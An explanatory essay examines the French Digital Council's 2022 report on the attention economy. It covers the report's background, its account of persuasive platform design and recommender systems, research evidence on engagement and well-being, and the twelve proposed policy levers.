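# The French Digital Council's 2022 report on the attention economy

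## The council, its report and the idea of an attention economy

In January 2022 the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the French Digital Council, published *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !* ("Your attention, please!"), a report on how online platforms compete for their users' time. Its subtitle translates as "What levers against the attention economy?" Anne Alombert and Olga Kokshagina, who both sat on the council, wrote the report. Alombert teaches philosophy at the University of Paris 8, and Kokshagina teaches innovation management at EDHEC Business School. They argue that companies funded by advertising design their interfaces and algorithms to hold people's attention, and that users lose some autonomy as a result. They then offer twelve possible responses for debate.

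### An advisory council

The French state created the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) by decree on 29 April 2011. The council advises the government and publishes reports, but it cannot make rules or penalise companies. In 2022 it worked alongside the secretary of state for digital transition, with Gilles Babinet and Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles as co-presidents. The prime minister appointed sixteen members, and the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate named four more from the deputies and senators. All twenty had two-year terms and were unpaid. According to its annual report for 2021–22, the council spent less than €50,000 on daily running and events in 2021, excluding salaries and premises.

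The council is officially independent, but the government's role in choosing its members has caused conflict. In December 2017 its president, Marie Ekeland, and 28 of the 29 other members resigned over a request to remove one member, the journalist and activist Rokhaya Diallo. Ekeland wrote that the way members were appointed could not guarantee the council's independence.

### How the report came about

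The members of the 2022 council took office in February 2021, according to the Conseil national du numérique's *Pour un numérique au service des savoirs* (2022). They spent their first year on five subjects: how people build knowledge, false information, democracy, digital currencies and attention. In the council's *Civilisation numérique*, a short synthesis of that year's thinking, they describe a commercial web that can draw people into an economy of "impulse, reaction and adrenaline", and they call on the public to take back control of digital technology.

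Alombert and Kokshagina list thirteen people they heard from. They include Yves Citton, a literature professor who has written at length on attention; the American literary theorist Katherine Hayles; the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, a council member; the law professor Célia Zolynski; and Bertrand de Faÿ, who teaches French in a lower secondary school. A class of law students at the Sorbonne also contributed. The list includes no economist and nobody from a large platform, even though the report discusses what those companies intend.

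The council published several of the interviews on its website before the report came out. It held three open workshops afterwards, which served more to discuss the report than to prepare it. The first, on 1 February 2022, covered law and drew about fifty people. The second, on 10 March, covered education, and the third, on 7 April, covered technology and business models. The book edition of July 2022 includes summaries of all three.

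The Conseil national du numérique's press release for the report is dated 13 January 2021, but the year must be a mistake for 2022. The release cites a decree of 13 February 2021 and treats the French presidency of the Council of the EU, which began in January 2022, as under way. (It also gives seventeen appointed members, where the council's other documents give sixteen.) The council's annual report places publication in January 2022, and a government reply to a deputy, on the website of the Assemblée nationale, also refers to a report from "last January". Only the press release gives the day as the 13th.

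### From scarce attention to attention for sale

Alombert and Kokshagina note that selling attention is much older than the internet. In eighteenth-century Paris, commercial bill-posters competed with the authorities for the attention of passers-by, so much that officials considered rules to keep their own notices legible. In 2004 Patrick Le Lay, who ran the television channel TF1, explained that his business was to sell "available human brain time" to Coca-Cola. The programmes relaxed viewers and made them receptive to advertisements, and advertisers paid to reach them in that state.

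The theory of an attention economy dates back to 1971, when Herbert Simon, an American economist and cognitive psychologist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, challenged the usual view of the information society. He argued that when information is plentiful, the attention people need to use it becomes scarce. Simon was thinking about organisations, where a manager may face more reports than anyone could read, and he wanted systems that would save decision-makers' attention. Alombert and Kokshagina remark that he did not consider that firms might try to capture the attention of whole populations.

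The name "attention economy" caught on through a 1997 essay by another American writer, Michael Goldhaber. He observed that people seek attention for its own sake and cannot live without it, since an infant who fails to hold its parents' interest will not survive. He predicted that exchanges of attention would displace exchanges of money on the internet. In their survey *L'économie de l'attention*, the France Télécom researchers Kessous, Mellet and Zouinar (2010) credit him with spotting the wish for recognition that later drove blogs and photo-sharing sites. But they find his theory barely sketched and think he underrated capitalism's ability to absorb new things, since advertising turns attention directly into profit.

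Alombert and Kokshagina make the same criticism, that attention acquired a price and money did not become just one form of attention among others. They are less convincing when they say Goldhaber thought power would lie with whoever *gives* attention. In Kessous and colleagues' summary, Goldhaber's star *receives* attention and can use it to obtain material goods from other people, which is close to what Alombert and Kokshagina believe.

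Goldhaber did not foresee the new intermediaries. Alombert and Kokshagina rely on Tim Wu, an American law professor, to explain their rise. The internet made information very cheap to spread, and the resulting excess created a market for businesses that sort it, such as social networks, video sites and news aggregators. Those businesses then used data about each person to tailor the information and the advertising. A platform also becomes more useful to everyone as more people join, so a few very large companies come to hold much of the world's attention.

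Competition among platforms does not necessarily help. Kessous and colleagues describe a model by the economist Josef Falkinger in which every firm must send a signal strong enough for consumers to notice. When one firm strengthens its signal, it adds to the general noise and raises the threshold for being noticed, so the other firms have to strengthen theirs too. Alombert and Kokshagina use this mechanism to explain why competition between platforms would wear attention down further.

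The council still sees a break between television and digital media. People carry their phones everywhere, most applications call for an immediate reaction, and companies can predict and target individual behaviour, whereas broadcasters could only target an audience. Users' activity also supplies the data that improve the system and bring in revenue.

### An argument about the name

By 2010 the phrase "attention economy" had two conflicting uses, and Kessous and colleagues built their article around the conflict. Researchers who draw on cognitive science treat attention as a limited resource and want to *protect* it by designing tools that help people avoid wasting it. Those who draw on economics and marketing want to *extract value* from it and look for a business model that will do so. Both start from Simon's premise. Kessous and colleagues thought that the two approaches would be hard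 to reconcile, and that a company that managed it would have an advantage over its competitors.

In their report, Alombert and Kokshagina adopt the second use and describe the attention economy as a set of devices that extract commercial value by capturing users' attention. Later they play on the first use, writing that a real *economy* of attention would economise it and keep it for things that matter, so the present system should be called a "diseconomy".

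Karl Pineau, a co-founder of the association Designers Éthiques and one of the people the council heard, would rather drop the term. He agrees that it usefully connects the way platforms earn money with the way they build their interfaces, but thinks it covers too much. Citton uses "attention" to mean people being attentive to one another and forming a society, while Pineau uses it to mean a person in front of a screen whom a service is pushing to do something. He says the word has also become associated with radical claims about screens and health that researchers still dispute. He prefers "persuasion", by which he means pushing someone towards an action, with or against their will and whether or not they are aware of it. He gives the example of Amazon, which wants a customer's visit to end in a purchase and does not care whether it lasts two minutes or three hours.

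The council reports this objection fairly, then suggests that "economy of manipulation" might make more sense, because platforms profile users so finely that they can almost anticipate what people want and steer them accordingly. But Pineau thinks that all design manipulates, since any interface directs the eye somewhere, and that what matters is whether the designer's intention matches the user's. The word "manipulation" does not make that distinction. A tax office that sends a reminder to pay wants what the recipient expects it to want. A social network that announces a friend's new photograph wants advertising revenue, while the recipient wants news of the friend.

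In ordinary speech the word also implies intent, but a few lines later Alombert and Kokshagina cite evidence against it. Mary Beth Hunzaker, a former Facebook employee, wrote on leaving the company in 2020 that its teams changed the algorithms without a unified view of how the parts interacted. The authors conclude that some of the harm may be an unplanned side effect. They keep the term "attention economy" for the rest of the report, which seems the safer choice.

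### Time spent or a purchase made

Pineau's point about Amazon fits a distinction in the council's report, which sorts online services by their main source of revenue. The authors adapted this classification from a 2016 report by Amar and Viossat for IGAS, the French inspectorate of social affairs.

| Main source of revenue | Examples | Commercial aim |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Google, Bing, Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, Dailymotion, YouTube | More time on the service |
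| Freemium | YouTube, Spotify, Deezer, Candy Crush | More time on the service |
| Paid subscription | Netflix, Disney+ | More time on the service |
| Commission or direct sale | Uber, Deliveroo, Airbnb, Amazon, Booking | A purchase, however long the visit |

With advertising, the user pays nothing and the advertiser pays for space. Advertisers find a space more appealing when it reaches more consumers and the advertisement is more relevant to each of them. Longer visits help with both, because they leave room for more advertisements and produce more data for targeting. A free service also gathers users quickly, which attracts further users, and the report gives this as one reason advertising became the most common model. A freemium service offers a free version and a paid one with no advertising or with extra features. Shops and booking sites have a different problem, getting visitors to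 buy. The report cites an estimate that only 3.5% of visitors to online stores buy anything, and links this to inventions such as Amazon's one-click purchase.

The table's categories are imprecise. YouTube appears in two rows, and WhatsApp would fit in none, since at the time it carried no advertising, charged nothing and benefited its owner, Facebook, only indirectly. A Netflix subscriber pays the same fee for one hour a month as for forty, so the company presumably cares about viewing time because people cancel subscriptions they hardly use. If that is right, advertising cannot be the only cause of the race for attention, and paying for a service does not free users from it. In their summary, Alombert and Kokshagina put most of the blame on data collection and targeted advertising, but their table points to other causes as well.

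They also try to put a price on attention. In the second quarter of 2018, Facebook took in about $6 per user worldwide and $8.76 per user in Europe. The European figure works out to $2.92 a month, or roughly €2.50. This is revenue before costs, averaged across heavy and occasional users. A business that earns so little from each person needs a great many users or a lot of their time, and preferably both.

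### Concentration, care and three ecologies

Alombert and Kokshagina discuss attention as more than a matter of time and money, drawing on two senses of the French phrase *faire attention*. It can mean being *attentif* (attentive, the opposite of distracted) or *attentionné* (considerate, the opposite of negligent or selfish). For them, attention is therefore both a mental capacity to concentrate and a social capacity to care for other people and one's surroundings. Joint attention, as when a parent and child knowingly look at the same book, combines the two.

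This is the merger that Pineau distrusts, and a feature of French vocabulary cannot justify it. The report has a better argument, from the education researcher Renaud Hétier, that a child who receives no attention will find it very hard to pay attention to anything else. On this view, concentration develops from care, so whatever disturbs relations between adults and children may also disturb the ability to concentrate. Evidence could support or undermine this claim about child development.

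A second idea comes from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who influenced the whole report. Stiegler described attention as a combination of "retentions" and "protentions", roughly what a person holds on to and what they expect. People bring memories of past perceptions to each new one, so two people with different pasts never see quite the same object. Stiegler counted memories held outside the body, in diaries, books and computers, as a further kind of retention. These can strengthen the mind or weaken it. A person who has written down an appointment no longer has to remember it, and one whose phone completes every word may stop attending to spelling. The council therefore refuses to condemn screens as such. If people have always formed their attention with the help of tools, criticism should address the particular design of a tool and the business behind it.

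Alombert and Kokshagina base the structure of their case on the work of Félix Guattari, another French philosopher, who in 1989 extended the word "ecology" to three domains: the mind, social relations and the natural environment. Guattari held that visible damage to the environment was only part of a deeper trouble in how people live together. Following his three domains, Alombert and Kokshagina examine how the attention economy affects mental activity, then social relations, and then people's relations with their surroundings.

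In using ecological language, the council also compares attention to natural resources. Following Stiegler, it argues that industry can exhaust attention much as it exhausts oil, unless something renews it. Attention is clearly limited in that people have only so many waking hours in a day. The claim that heavy use damages the *capacity* to attend is empirical and much harder to establish.

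## What the report says platforms do to users' attention and autonomy

Alombert and Kokshagina begin their account of the damage with advertising revenue, which rises when people are more active. Platform staff therefore work to increase engagement, meaning time spent, clicks, likes, comments and shares. They then use data from this activity to help choose posts that keep each person there longer. The evidence is good for some steps in this account, but weakest for the last, that longer visits harm people's minds.

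### How a test picks the winner

Companies improve their services through A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a feature to different groups of users at the same time and then give everyone the version that did better. Alombert and Kokshagina object that companies neither tell users about these tests nor pay them for taking part. It is also hard to decide what "better" means. The two quote Nathan Jurgenson, a sociologist who works for Snapchat's parent company, who says platforms first assumed that figures such as likes would show what interested people, but people then began trying to influence the figures.

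An example with invented numbers shows how judging a design by viewing time can go wrong. A video company gives 10,000 people an application that stops after each clip, and another 10,000 people one that starts the next clip automatically. The first group watches for an average of 40 minutes a day, and 70% of them say afterwards that the time was well spent. The second group averages 46 minutes, and 61% say the same. If the company judges by viewing time, it adopts autoplay, because the second group watched 15% more. But 900 fewer people in that group thought their time was well spent, which the company would only know if it had asked them.

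Time spent and satisfaction can also rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a real test on a short-video platform, in which researchers trained the recommender system partly on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. Over seven days, watch time and reported satisfaction both increased. A week is too short to tell whether people would still be glad of the extra viewing after a year, but the result suggests that the conflict in the invented example comes partly from what the company chooses to measure.

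Platforms also use the data to target advertising. When Facebook added other reactions to its "like" button in 2016, it gained a record of users' emotions, which Alombert and Kokshagina say it can use to adjust each person's feed and prolong the visit. They go too far when they repeat a claim by Shoshana Zuboff, the theorist of "surveillance capitalism", that platforms sell advertisers certainty because every targeted advertisement is sure to work. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that only 3.5% of visitors to online shops buy anything.

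### Triggers, rewards and streaks

Many persuasive designs draw on captology, the study of computers as tools of persuasion, which B. J. Fogg developed at Stanford University. Alombert and Kokshagina also use Nir Eyal's book *Hooked*, which describes a four-phase cycle. A *trigger*, such as a notification, prompts an *action*, such as opening the application. The action brings a *reward*, and the user then makes an *investment* of time, money, posts or contacts, which gives them a reason to come back. After enough repetitions, people open the application without a notification, often because they fear missing something.

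Unpredictable rewards hold people more strongly than predictable ones. A user scrolling through a feed does not know whether the next post will be dull or enjoyable, much as a gambler at a slot machine does not know which pull will pay. Platforms can exploit the same curiosity with notifications, for example by telling a user that a friend has tagged them in a photograph but not showing it until they open the application.

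Other rewards come from people. A like signals approval, and the person who receives one may feel obliged to return it. The council adds that each like releases dopamine, which it calls the hormone of pleasure, motivation and addiction. Its source is *Dopamine*, a web series from the broadcaster Arte, which is weak evidence for a claim about the brain.

Snapchat's streaks show how the parts work together. When two users exchange at least one message a day for three days in a row, a small flame appears beside their conversation with the number of days the exchange has lasted. To keep it, each of them must send a snap at least every 24 hours. The hourglass that appears as the deadline approaches is the trigger. Sending a snap is the action, and the surviving flame and the friend's reply are the reward. The growing number is the investment, because users have much more to lose after a long streak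 than a short one.

The streak's reward is quite predictable, unlike a slot machine's. The streak seems to rely on loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than gaining it, which Alombert and Kokshagina discuss in connection with video games. It also makes each user responsible for the other's loss. Two friends who live far apart might be grateful for the daily prompt, but two others might exchange meaningless pictures for months because neither wants to be the one who stops.

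Eyal's book is good evidence of what designers have tried to do, but it does not show how well they succeeded. The council's figures on compulsive checking do not show this either. The council states in one place that people check their phones every 15 minutes or less, which would come to at least 64 times in a sixteen-hour day, but elsewhere that French people check theirs 26.6 times a day, or once every 36 minutes. Alombert and Kokshagina recall that people once spent whole afternoons beside a landline to avoid missing a call. They concede that some anxious checking may come with having friends, but they object to companies encouraging it for profit.

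### When a suggestion replaces a choice

Recommender systems work largely by imitation, selecting things that resemble what a person liked before or that people with similar tastes liked. Alombert and Kokshagina connect this with the French anthropologist René Girard, who held that people desire things because other people desire or own them. Likes and share counts display these desires, and recommendations spread them further. The council fears that people will lose their individual desires.

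Stiegler thought that automatic suggestions produce the expectations they appear to predict, which he called "protentions". On this view, when a search engine completes a query, it leads the user away from what they were looking for and towards something calculated from what everyone else has looked for. Alombert and Kokshagina add that invention depends on hesitation, mistakes and odd questions, so scientific research could eventually suffer.

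The report claims that suggestions change what people want and that this change makes them less free. The second claim does not follow from the first. A friend who recommends a novel can also make someone want to read it, but few people would think the friend has made that person less free.

One way to judge a platform's suggestion is to ask whether the person already had an aim. Someone who types half a street name and accepts the completion reaches their aim sooner, while someone who opens an app to answer a message and is still watching clips forty minutes later has lost track of what they came to do. Suggestions are harder to judge when the person had no aim and only wanted to see what was on. A suggestion then serves them if they could easily have refused it or asked for something different, and if they are still content with it afterwards.

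There is now good evidence that suggestions can change people's choices for some time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave American users of X (formerly Twitter) either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their views on policy more conservative. Switching to the chronological feed had little effect on their views, according to a summary by Nature Asia. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, attributes the difference to users still following accounts they had begun to follow under the algorithm. The experiment did not change which party people identified with.

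This supports Stiegler's first claim, since the algorithm had a lasting effect on what looked like users' own choices. Its support for the second is less clear, because some of those users may have discovered accounts they were glad to find.

A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes even closer to his description, because the recommender system was predicting behaviour that the company itself had caused. A platform's temporary campaign for a social good changed users' behaviour. The system treated the new behaviour as a sign of their tastes and adjusted their feeds to match, so engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

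Suggestions can also start from what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the ordinary one 29%, and had no preference in 23% of cases. Another group set their preferences through a structured manual method and showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed.

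### What people click and what they say they want

The council's case depends on a gap between what people click on and what they value. If people clicked only on what they valued, a system that maximised clicks would serve them well. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

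Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and researchers often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) But they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. These results partly support the council, because engagement ranking favoured divisive material that people said they did not want. However, users did not find the feed as a whole worse.

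Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. This result is relevant to the "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's idea that personalisation encloses people among opinions they already hold. Alombert and Kokshagina report that researchers dispute how far such bubbles exist, and cite a 2016 study by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, who found that people limit their own exposure to other opinions more than algorithms do. Giving users what they ask for could therefore reduce that exposure further. However, the simulation used only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform could look for more courteous tweets from the other side to show them.

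People's explanations for the gap are harder to study. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed twenty Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts. They blamed algorithms that put engagement ahead of quality. When asked to arrange a feed for an imaginary person, they produced one that was more reliable than a feed built for engagement, and they found it more satisfying. Kim and colleagues left out people who showed no such gap, so we cannot tell from the study how common it is. People may also have better intentions when choosing for somebody else than when choosing for themselves.

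The largest of these experiments had mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternatives, such as feeds that favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

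The experiment is only limited evidence against the council's suggestion that ranking tightly controls attention. A different ranking changed people's habits by no more than a few seconds, but the extension worked only on desktop computers and mostly adjusted feeds that the platforms had already filled. The experiment is better evidence against the simpler belief that companies must give up engagement whenever they make a feed less divisive.

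### Three findings from inside the companies

Alombert and Kokshagina support their talk of manipulation with the platforms' own research. They begin with an experiment Facebook ran in January 2012, and quote a journalist who called it "mental manipulation" of 683,003 users. The correct number is 689,003, as the original paper by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock shows. The council also writes that Facebook increased or reduced the number of positive and negative posts in people's feeds, but the researchers only withheld posts. For one week, each post of the targeted kind, positive or negative, had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time a user loaded the feed.

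The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations, which is a tenth of what researchers usually call small. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and four more negative words in every ten thousand. Kramer and his colleagues counted words and did not ask people how they felt. The paper also found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% less, which fits the council's argument better because it suggests that emotional material keeps users active.

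The council's complaint that companies experiment on people without telling them has firmer support. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, written on behalf of the journal that had published Facebook's experiment, Verma (2014) was concerned that the company's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out, though as a private company it did not have to follow the American rules on human research.

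The second study is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). Alombert and Kokshagina write that it covered seven countries but name only six, leaving out Japan, and they do not explain what it found. Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 with users who had algorithmic feeds, measuring what share of each group saw tweets by members of parliament. An amplification of 0% means the tweets reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means they reached twice as large a share of the group with algorithmic feeds.

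In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Huszár and colleagues found no such link when they compared individual politicians, and the algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. They could not explain the pattern. Their study shows that ranking changes who gets heard, but it did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so it is weak evidence for an "economy of manipulation".

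The third finding comes from internal documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. The council writes that Instagram worsens the feelings of "the 32%" of adolescents who report feeling bad about their bodies, which implies that 32% of adolescents feel this way and that Instagram makes all of them feel worse. The Wall Street Journal article it cites is widely quoted as reporting that 32% of teenage girls said that *when* they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. On that reading, the figure is the share of girls who blamed Instagram and doesn't include boys.

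The council writes that the documents demonstrate Instagram's role in adolescents' distress. The girls' answers cannot demonstrate this, because they record what the girls believed and do not compare them with similar girls who did not use the app. The answers are still a good reason for the company to investigate.

Haugen also alleged that Facebook changed its algorithms before the 2020 American election to slow the spread of false information, and changed them back afterwards to favour growth. If so, the company abandoned a setting it knew was safer. She also suggested that the reversal helped people organise the attack on the Capitol, but that is much harder to prove.

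### Health, childhood and concentration

The chapter on harm is titled "Why is this attention economy harmful to living things?", which assumes the answer. Alombert and Kokshagina are more careful in the text, where they write that research on health is unsettled, that researchers have struggled to prove harm, and that cause is difficult to separate from correlation. For example, heavy use of social networks may cause poor sleep, or people may use the networks heavily because they cannot sleep. Alombert and Kokshagina also note that the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder, but that addiction to screens or smartphones is not a recognised diagnosis.

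The report also lists benefits. Online consultations and other digital tools have helped people with insomnia and depression, and social networks can strengthen existing friendships, especially when the friends also meet in person. Small children can learn from a screen if an adult uses it with them.

The council's discussion of childhood relies heavily on Michel Desmurget, a French neuroscientist and author of the combative book *La fabrique du crétin digital* ("The making of the digital cretin"). He calculates that teenagers spend an average of 6 hours 40 minutes a day on recreational screens, or more than 2,400 hours a year, equal to two and a half school years. These figures cover all kinds of recreational use, so they don't measure how much of that time is due to persuasive design. Alombert and Kokshagina warn that such averages are striking but hide large social differences. They add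 that the effect of screens on development shrinks once researchers account for a lack of toys, outings and available adults.

The recent experiments by Milli and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues studied adults, and a null result for adult well-being does not show that platforms are safe for a thirteen-year-old. The council's evidence on adolescents consists mostly of correlations, including one between poor mental health and spending more than two hours a day on social networks.

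The studies the report cites disagree about whether heavy use wears out the ability to concentrate. Some researchers found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, while others found no notable harm, or even better performance on certain tasks. The evidence on memory is also mixed. People who expect to find information online remember less of it and more about where to find it, which fits Stiegler's view that external memory can strengthen the mind as well as weaken it. Much of the rest of the chapter draws on philosophers and cultural critics. Jonathan Crary, for instance, argues that constant demands on attention are eliminating the idle moments in which people daydream. He may be right, but the council gives no data on how much people daydreamed before.

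## The twelve proposals and the EU laws settled in 2022

Although the evidence of harm was unsettled, Alombert and Kokshagina concluded that public authorities had every reason to act. They call their proposals "levers", and the press release for Alombert and Kokshagina's report counts twelve:

1. A right to know how a service captures attention
2. A European policy on business models that depend on attention
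3. A right to configure content and senders
4. Penalties for abusive and deceptive design
5. A stronger right to disconnect
6. A right to interoperability between platforms
7. Campaigns about the psychological and social effects of the attention economy
8. More critical and practical teaching about digital media
9. A mission for schools to design and test digital tools that develop deep and joint attention
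10. Research across disciplines on "technologies of the mind", which would feed into the training of teachers and carers
11. Policies on the places where people live
12. Support for new digital tools that strengthen joint attention and social ties

The release lists six legal measures and five social or educational ones, and its closing call for new tools brings the total to twelve. Most of the proposals are tentative, and in the report the headings of all six legal measures and two of the five social and educational ones end with a question mark. When the council asked the authors to pick a favourite, Kokshagina chose the European policy and the mission for schools. Alombert would not choose, because she thought the response had to combine law, economics, technology and education.

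### Rights borrowed from other fields

The right to know how a service captures attention comes from a 2019 article by the law professor Célia Zolynski and two co-authors, who modelled it on data protection law. A company would have to explain clearly which techniques it uses and why. It could capture attention only for explicit and legitimate purposes, and only as much as its service requires. Labels might also show users the engagement score a platform has given each post. The Fing, a French internet think tank, suggested that companies appoint "attention protection officers" to advise designers and check their work.

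The limit to what a service requires is the most demanding part. Snapchat would struggle to show that people need streaks to exchange messages. Information alone might achieve less. Katherine Hayles told the council that people who understand a device's design can resist it better, but Éric Salobir, a council member, said that people find it extremely hard to overcome their cognitive biases. If he is right, many users would keep scrolling even after reading the label.

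The right to configure comes from the Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), France's human rights commission, which recommended it in a July 2021 opinion on online hate. Users could favour some kinds of content, refuse others and decide how the platform presents them. They could restrict their feed to friends and pages they follow, or open it to strangers. They could also ask for "neutral" content, chosen without personalisation. The CNCDH wanted quick settings for most people and detailed ones for those who like to adjust them.

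Forestier, Broadbent and colleagues (2021), in *D'une économie de l'attention à une culture de l'attention*, a draft white paper that the council cites, adopted the same right and suggested that users should also choose how much serendipity they want. They cautioned that people will not use a control that makes the service less convenient. Someone who has just opened an application is impatient and may dismiss any question about settings. The weak results for manual settings in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* support this worry, so a right to configure probably needs good design as much as good law.

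Employees already had a right to disconnect under a 2016 French law, which requires companies to regulate their digital tools so that staff can have their rest and holidays. The essayist Evgeny Morozov called this merely a privilege of ignoring work emails outside office hours, and asked what employees would gain if they spent the time refreshing Facebook instead. The proposal for a wider right is the least developed of the six legal proposals. Alombert and Kokshagina repeat Morozov's criticism but do not say what the wider right would contain. An employer can stop sending messages at night, but it is unclear what Facebook would owe a user who can already close the application.

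Interoperability would let people on different social networks communicate, as customers of different telephone companies already do. The council had set out a series of options in 2020:

- **Contacts:** users keep their connections when they move to another network.
- **Messages:** users of one network exchange private messages with users of another.
- **Content:** users read posts on another network, and perhaps publish there or respond.

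Someone who dislikes Instagram's feed may stay because their friends are there. Interoperability would let them leave and keep in touch with those friends, or read the same posts in chronological order through other software. It would make alternatives easier to choose, but it wouldn't improve the alternatives themselves, which might also depend on advertising.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

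The proposal to penalise abusive and deceptive design draws on three categories that the report takes from the American law professor Woodrow Hartzog. *Abusive* design exploits people's cognitive limits, *deceptive* design misleads them, and *dangerous* design makes them vulnerable. Salobir compares such designs to subliminal images, which French rules forbid in advertising because viewers cannot defend themselves against something they do not consciously see. The comparison fits a misleading button better than it fits autoplay, which people can see but may still find hard to resist.

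Karl Pineau of Designers Éthiques asked the council where a ban would stop. He looks for a mismatch of intentions, which is plain in some "dark patterns", interfaces that get people to do things they would not otherwise do. His example is a window that invited people to upgrade from Windows 8 to Windows 10 and offered two buttons, "OK" and "Install now". Many people would take "OK" to mean that they had read the message and did not want to install anything, but it also started the installation. Pineau thinks outsiders can hardly ever tell whether a company did something like this on purpose.

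He had tried to measure the problem. Designers Éthiques' *Persuasive design* describes a grid that he and Aurélia Fabre released in 2021, which grades a service from A to G on weighted criteria. But Pineau told the council that the scoring relied on subjective judgements. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against attention-grabbing design, had popularised a much simpler measure, the time people spend, but it ignores what they are doing. Designers' professional habits are not a reliable guide either. Pineau recalls a quiz for designers that compared two screens asking users to import their contacts. One had a large button to accept and a tiny one to skip, and the other gave both choices equal prominence. According to the quiz, the first was better because it was clearer.

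Alombert and Kokshagina propose building shared indicators before banning anything. They cite the Fing's idea of "retro-design", in which people take an interface apart to see how it steers its users. They also cite the innovation lab of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which wanted more expertise for regulators, research on harmful designs, and publicity about bad practices so users could leave.

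This is reasonable, but legislators don't have to wait for a perfect scale. Forestier and colleagues drafted a ban on interfaces whose purpose *or effect* is to undermine consumers' autonomy. Under that wording, nobody would have to prove what Microsoft intended. A regulator could ask how many people pressed "OK" without wanting the upgrade. It would still have to decide how many were too many, so Pineau's objection partly holds. Methods for evaluating dark patterns are also still being developed, and Designers Éthiques has been supporting a doctoral thesis on the subject since June 2025.

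### Schools and tools

The educational proposals start with public campaigns, like those against tobacco. Germany had already run one that asked parents whether they had spoken to their child that day. The council's interviewees disagreed about what schools should teach. Clemi, the French centre for media education, wanted more time for the subject. Its coordinators reported that pupils in special media classes were more critical of information than older pupils who had not taken them, though this was an impression from the field, not a controlled comparison. Renaud Hétier thought critical analysis of technology was not necessarily the priority. He wanted schools to offer calm, sustained activities to compensate for an overstimulating environment elsewhere.

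The council wants to combine the two by having teachers and pupils help design digital tools. At a lower secondary school in Saint-Paul-de-Fenouillet, in the south of France, teachers held six months of seminars on attention with outside researchers. They considered having pupils invent a false news story, watch it spread on social networks and then deny it. Bertrand de Faÿ, who started the seminars, acknowledged that this might add to disinformation.

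The proposal on living places has little evidence behind it. Serge Tisseron cites a 2003 study by Valerie Goby, who found that people in Singapore with less physical space spent more time online. He also suggests that American teenagers use their phones partly because they have nowhere to meet. New meeting places might well be worth building anyway, but the Singapore study cannot show how much they would reduce screen time in France.

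The simplest technical idea is to turn notifications off by default, so that users switch on the few they want instead of switching off the rest. The council is more enthusiastic about shared annotation. Hypothes.is lets a group of readers attach comments to passages of a web page, and Ligne de temps offers something similar for video. To write a comment, a reader has to stop and go back over the text, and seeing what others found worth noting creates a form of joint attention. The report cites no trial of either tool, though, and a keen reading group may already be attentive without the software.

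### Why not subscriptions or bans?

Alombert and Kokshagina suggest that subscriptions could protect attention by replacing advertising, but they list several reasons for doubt. Few people will pay while similar services are free. Those with money could avoid advertisements while everyone else kept seeing them or lost access. A 2019 survey by the McGuffin Creative Group estimated that charging users would lose WhatsApp 11% of them and Facebook 36%, although what people say they would pay is a poor guide to what they do. Paid services can also try to hold attention, as video services do when they start the next programme automatically. Alombert and Kokshagina were also unsure whether a government could lawfully force a platform to change its business model.

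The council also considered Brave, a web browser that replaces targeted advertisements with generic ones and gives websites and creators tokens for each view. It objected that Brave still treats attention as a commodity.

Bans on users were the other obvious remedy. On 31 August 2021, China announced that minors could play online games only at weekends, and for only three hours. The report calls for protection that does not sacrifice other freedoms. Tisseron went further and argued that the Chinese government wanted to stop teenagers from talking to one another, since it had not restricted social networks or offline games. The council offers no evidence for this guess about the government's motives.

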